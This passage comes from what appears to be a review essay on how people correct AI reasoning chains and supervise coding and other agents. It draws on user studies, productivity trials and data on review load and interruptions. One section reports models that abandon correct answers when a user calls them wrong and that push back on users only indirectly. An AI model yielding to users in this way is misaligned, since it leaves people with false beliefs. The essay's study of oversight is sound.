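The 24 participants came from a local university and had backgrounds in computer science or related subjects. The researchers assigned them to Vis-CoT or a comparison group, but don't report group sizes or significance tests. Vis-CoT users took 285.2 seconds per task and made 2.1 interventions on average, while those who could only regenerate took 410.5 seconds. Vis-CoT scored 88.2 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 65.5 for the regenerate-only system. Trust ratings were 4.6 out of 5 for Vis-CoT and 2.8 for the regenerate-only system.

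Vis-CoT saved time only when the model's first solution was wrong. When it was right, people took longer with the graph, so the average saving depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Llama 2 made many, but with a model that is nearly always right on such problems, the graph could slow people down overall.

It's also unclear how people produced the accuracy figures. The paper says it used the official test sets, and GSM8K's has 1,319 problems. At 285 seconds each, those would take about 104 hours, or about 13 hours per person if eight people shared the work. The participants may have worked on only a sample, but the paper doesn't say so. Its reference list names the wrong co-authors for well-known papers, including *Tree of Thoughts*, which is another reason to treat its numbers with caution.

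Even if the numbers are right, they measure what a person and a model achieve together. A user who already knows the answer can write it into the chain. Pather and colleagues didn't measure how well participants would have done without the model, and in the Manual Correction System's test, a person working alone did better than a person correcting the model's chains.

### Different measures of effort and success

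The four systems had different alternatives to beat, and their designers counted different things.

| Study | Who corrected | Alternative | Effort | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* | People, number not given | Model alone, voting or a person alone | Seconds and dollars | Right final answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly a program with the solution | Correction by reply | Rounds, tokens and time per edit | Right answer and reasoning, or the targeted step right |
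| Schröppel | 80 people online | Same correction method with ordinary chains | Ease-of-use rating | Wrong solution put right after the user noticed it |
| Pather and colleagues | Up to 24 people from a university | Accepting or regenerating | Seconds and interventions | Right final answer |

A correction rate of 60% in Schröppel's study isn't comparable to one of 72% in Zhou's. Schröppel's participants had to find the mistake and explain it, while QAgent had a reference solution, and a success in Zhou's measure may concern only one step of the chain. Rounds are also a poor measure of effort, because a five-word reply and an edit that replaces half a chain each count as one round. Counting rounds also leaves out the time someone spends deciding that a chain is fine.

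The evidence suggests that editing the chain works better than replying once someone knows what is wrong, at least with larger models. The evidence that editing takes less effort is weaker. *Deep Interaction* reports a time saving without giving a unit. In *Editing with AI*, doctors changed drafts faster by editing than by instructing, but the drafts were answers to patients rather than reasoning. Correcting the chain has its clearest advantage over starting again when the model keeps making the same mistake. If the mistakes vary between attempts, a vote among several attempts may work as well with no human effort.

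A useful experiment would give the same chains, some faulty and some correct, to separate groups that edit the chain, reply, give feedback on steps, can only regenerate, or start a new chat with a correction. Another group would solve the problems without a model. The researchers would time everything from the moment a chain appears, and count a repair that introduces a new mistake as a failure. They would also need to test several models, because any correction method looks worthwhile with an older model that often fails.

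### When the correction is wrong

The easier it is to change a model's reasoning, the more damage a mistaken user can do. If the clerk changes a correct 288 to 298, a model that follows the edit will calculate a discount of £29.80 and a total of £273.20. Every later step will be consistent with the wrong product, so the chain will look sound to the next reader. Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk but didn't measure it. In their tests, QAgent's reference solutions made wrong corrections much less likely than in ordinary use.

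However, one of their printed examples contains a wrong correction. In the problem, two lines show how the voltage of two power sources falls as the current rises, and a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model knew this rule but misread which line was steeper. The first reply repeated the rule and told the model to check the lines, but it made the same mistake. The next reply falsely claimed that a steeper line means a *lower* resistance and spelled out the conclusions that followed. The model adopted the false rule and chose option D, as it also did after the human guidance printed alongside. A check of the final answer would count this as a successful correction, but a user who learned the rule from that chain would get the next problem wrong.

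A user can also be wrong about whether there's a mistake. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model that was told its answer was wrong abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, saying "wrong" to all of them would lose about 18 to 26 right answers and gain about one. The model received its earlier answer without the reasoning, so it had little to check the complaint against.

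Keeping the reasoning in the conversation can protect a right answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* reports that, with no earlier solution before it, a short wrong note overturned 27.6% of right answers, or 40.2% if it included a false explanation. With the full correct reasoning in view, the figures in one version of the test were 1.9% and 20.5%. But keeping earlier reasoning in view also made models less likely to accept a short correct note. Replying often works less well than editing, perhaps because the old reasoning is still there to support the old answer, but that may also make replying safer when the old answer is right.

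*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it tested could correct some planted errors, although all except DeepSeek's R1 lost accuracy. In one example, a model noticed that a discount should be 30%, not 50%, because the question contained the right number. But the question may not contradict a wrong assumption that the user adds, such as a discount on delivery that the shop doesn't offer. Larger models may also be more easily misled by a bad edit. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that they followed their written steps more closely than smaller models did in a task of tracking letters as they swapped places.

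Pather and colleagues suggest that the model should object clearly when a user's change seems badly wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often disagree with users indirectly and mix in agreement, and a study of 300 people suggests that this may leave false beliefs uncorrected. A plain statement such as "96 × 3 is 288, so I have not used 298" would be hard to miss, but a model that overrides users' edits would sometimes override correct ones.

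How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the clerk does as well as Lim's students did with plain chains, finding the faulty step in 88% of wrong chains and raising a false alarm on 7.7% of correct ones. If one in ten of 1,000 quotes is wrong, the clerk would find the error in about 88 and wrongly suspect 69. If the model improves until only one in fifty is wrong, the clerk would find about 18 errors and wrongly suspect 75 correct chains, so four out of five suspicions would be mistaken. The false-alarm rate comes from only 26 judgements, and a clerk who redoes the multiplication before editing would drop many of those suspicions. But at the one-in-fifty rate, a clerk who edits without checking would introduce errors into more quotes than they fix, and a system that follows edits faithfully would carry those errors into the total.

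## How does the effort change with code and long-running agents?

Suppose the pen supplier asks an AI agent to add its pricing rules to the company's web shop. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. This one changes a dozen files. Its code for the shopping basket takes 10% off the pens and then adds delivery, but its code for the invoice adds delivery first and then takes 10% off the total. A customer who orders the usual 12 boxes sees £264.20 in the basket and gets an invoice for £263.70.

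Each file looks sensible by itself, like the later steps of the pens chain. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare two of the twelve files, and the totals they produce differ by only 50p.

Programmers have aids that readers of a chain usually lack. A test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with a known answer. A test that checks whether both files produce £264.20 would fail on the invoice and show roughly where to look. Version control stores earlier versions of the files, so the supplier can undo the whole change in seconds, but that won't recall invoices the shop has already emailed.

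### Reviewing and repairing AI code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial conducted for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed.

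The researchers labelled screen recordings of some of the work in ten-second units. In 44 tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. This can't explain the slowdown alone, because tasks that take 19% longer with AI have extra time equal to 16% of their total, and developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. The 9% may leave out some checking, though, because testing and debugging had a separate label.

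Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they didn't keep much of the code they read. One "wasted at least an hour" on a problem before discarding the AI's code and writing his own. In the exit survey, 12 of the 16 developers (75%) said they read every line of AI code, and nine (56%) said they often had to make major changes to it.

The developers' own estimates of how AI affected their time were badly wrong. Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Yet they predicted well which tasks would take longer than others, so a poor general sense of time doesn't explain the error. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster. The eye doctors in *Editing with AI* showed a similar gap between time and perceived effort.

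These developers knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they had more experience with. An expert who can write the right code quickly gains little from reading an AI's attempt. They were also using AI tools from early 2025.

METR tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

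Agents made tasks harder to time because developers would often start an agent on one task, work on another while they waited, and then struggle to say how long the first had taken. The update has no figures for review time, so METR has no later figure to compare with the 9% from early 2025. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier mismatch in mind.

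### More code than people can review

In a company, the person who reviews AI-written code is often not the one who asked for it. Developers submit their changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the changes join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

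| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with a silent human approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

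Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. If the percentages in the table apply to the same dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work mainly by approving twice as many without comment. So people hadn't stopped reviewing carefully, but the log doesn't show how many of the silent approvals followed a careful reading.

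After the goal was set, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the end of the process. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. This time includes nights and hours spent in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily read for 20% longer. AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

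The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These tests are weak, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss undiscovered defects, serious failures in use and code that is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

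When He's team compared similar pull requests at the company, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review as the others, but review coverage fell as the volume grew. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for the public AI projects of 224 organizations. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points below the rate of about 80% for the rest. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

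Other open-source projects may be more lenient. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review, although project owners may read changes without recording a review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

Automated review does some of this work but also adds new work. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether the comments AI posted were valid, and 67% edited, left out, verified or otherwise worked on AI review comments. Reviewers may then have to check both AI-written code and the AI comments on it.

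### Editing a plan before the agent acts

Correcting a plan should take less effort than correcting its results, because the plan is shorter and the agent hasn't done anything yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The agent planned everyday tasks such as exchanging currency, booking a television repair or setting alarms, then carried them out in a simulation.

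The study had four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could supervise each action. The planning tools let people add, delete, rewrite or split a step. During execution, supervising participants could approve the next action, comment on it so that the agent tried again, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves.

Splitting steps was useful because the agent turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action. One task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. If the plan put both transactions in one step, the agent might perform only one of them. The participant would have to change such a plan to suit the software, even if the text was entirely right. A reader of a reasoning chain rarely needs to know how software will handle each step.

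According to its abstract, the study found that agents can work well when the plan is good and people help carry it out, but that people easily trust plans that only seem plausible. The second finding matches what happened when people read fluent reasoning chains. A plan is short enough to read in full, but a reader can still overlook a missing detail. Someone checking the television repair plan will notice that the model number is missing only if they remember that the request included it.

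The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about when people intervene. People in a pilot study had rated all three tasks with faulty plans as riskier than the three with correct plans. If participants edited the repair plan more than the alarm plan, they might have noticed its faults or just been more careful with a riskier task. No real money moved, either, so participants lost nothing if they made mistakes, even on the riskier tasks.

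### Editing a message and running the agents again

If an agent has gone wrong, a person can go back to an earlier point, change something and let it continue. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that does this for teams of agents. In the team it was tested on, one agent gives instructions and others browse the web, read files, or write and run code. The user can edit any earlier message between them. AGDebugger then restores the agents to their state at that point, runs them again from the edited message, and keeps the old run for comparison.

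Regenerating after an edit is harder with agents because they have also changed things outside the text. Deleting the later messages doesn't return a web browser to the page it was on. AGDebugger therefore saves each agent's state before every message. For the browsing agent, it saves the web address and the position on the page, but not everything running inside the page or on the remote site. If the agent had already submitted an order form, going back to the form wouldn't cancel the order.

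In the first part of the study, six computer scientists at Microsoft had 15 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs. When they could edit messages, they read for about 10 minutes on average before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a read-only version, but five of the six preferred to have the editing tools.

In the second part, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer, given a list of the errors the first group had found. One of the two tasks involved looking up a baseball player's statistics. The browsing agent had misread the table, and the agent in charge had left out necessary instructions, such as sorting the table first. As an example of the kind of edit needed, the paper shows a user making one agent's request to another more specific.

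All eight people edited messages, several of them five times, but only two got the agents to the exact answer. With so few participants, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 65%. The study had no comparison group that simply restarted the agents, so it's unclear whether the edits helped even those two. The result suggests that knowing what went wrong is often not enough to fix it. A better instruction still has to pass through several agents, any of which can make a new mistake.

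Participants also valued the edits because changing one message and watching what followed helped them understand why the agents were failing. They rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5. An edit can be a useful experiment even if it doesn't produce the right answer, though it would count as a failure in a correction rate.

In interviews before the tool was built, developers described failed runs that resemble the faulty chains in Zhou and colleagues' account. Agents often made a reasonable plan and carried out the first few steps correctly, then got stuck on one, which made the later steps go wrong. The developers wanted to return to the last good point and retry from there. This doesn't show that they would have corrected the middle and kept the ending, and when an agent has clicked through the wrong web pages, the ending usually contains nothing worth keeping.

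### How often people step in

Most people who use agents approve actions, interrupt the agent or send it a new instruction, rather than editing plans or old messages. The largest figures on this come from the companies that sell the agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

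Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may come from how the company counts them. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting one, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt, so the two may correct the agent equally often but have different interruption rates. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who stop after ten.

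People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. But the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many people presumably wait for the agent to finish and then correct it in their next message, which doesn't count as an interruption.

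Long runs leave more to check at once. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A mistake in the first minute of such a turn can affect the rest of the work before the user looks at it. On Anthropic's API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on that interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each of 100 actions in a run independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs would contain at least one. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain jobs, with dozens in a run that sends invoices and none in many programming runs.

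OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own researchers. In the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The four to eight hours are the time a person would have needed, not how long the agent ran or how long the intervention took.

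By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, the staff could not watch all of the work as it happened, even if they did nothing else. The company doesn't say how much of the output people read afterwards.

### Approving an action and correcting a step

When the pen supplier's agent asks to send 40 invoices, the clerk sees a request to do what the supplier wanted. The mistake is in the discount rule the agent wrote 20 minutes earlier. The clerk can approve the request without assessing that rule, and refusing it wouldn't correct the rule.

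Frequent permission requests don't solve this. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for such requests in Claude Code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, because people tire of confirming. The 93% rate is consistent with his view, but also with people carefully reviewing requests that are sensible 93% of the time. As with doctors' unedited drafts, the rate alone doesn't show how many people approve without thinking, and someone would have to plant harmful requests to find out.

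The ways of stepping in demand different things of a person.

| Response | Does the person have to find the faulty step? | Does the person have to say what is right? | What happens to the earlier mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the next action | No | No | It stays |
| Interrupt and explain | Often only roughly | Usually | It stays unless the agent repairs it |
| Restore an earlier version and rerun | Well enough to go back far enough | No | It goes from the files, but not from emails already sent |
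| Edit an earlier message and rerun | Yes | Yes | The new run replaces it, as far as the saved state allows |
| Edit a step in a chain | Yes | Yes | The edit replaces it, but later steps may still use it |

Only the last two rows are close to each other. The evidence on how people edit agents' messages comes from 14 people, and the much larger datasets on approvals and interruptions can't show how often people would correct a step in a chain or whether they would choose the right one.

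The findings on reading apply better to reasoning chains. Programmers discarded most AI suggestions after looking at them, and AGDebugger's users spent two thirds of their time reading before they edited anything. Someone correcting a long chain would probably also spend most of their time finding the place to edit. When reviewers at He's company had too much to read, they kept commenting on about the same number of changes and let the rest through. People given many chains to check might do the same, though they would have no colleague waiting for their approval.

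Automated tests work only in part for chains of reasoning. A program can recalculate 96 × 3 as easily as it can test code, and could mark the second step of the pens order before anyone reads it. But it can't determine from the arithmetic whether the discount should cover delivery. The supplier's invoice test has the same weakness, because whoever writes it has to know that the answer is £264.20.

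Mistaken edits are easier to undo in a chain than in an agent's work. If the clerk types 298 instead of 288 and the model recalculates the order, the clerk can correct the number and run it again, provided that someone notices before the quote goes out. An agent with the same wrong number might already have charged the customer.
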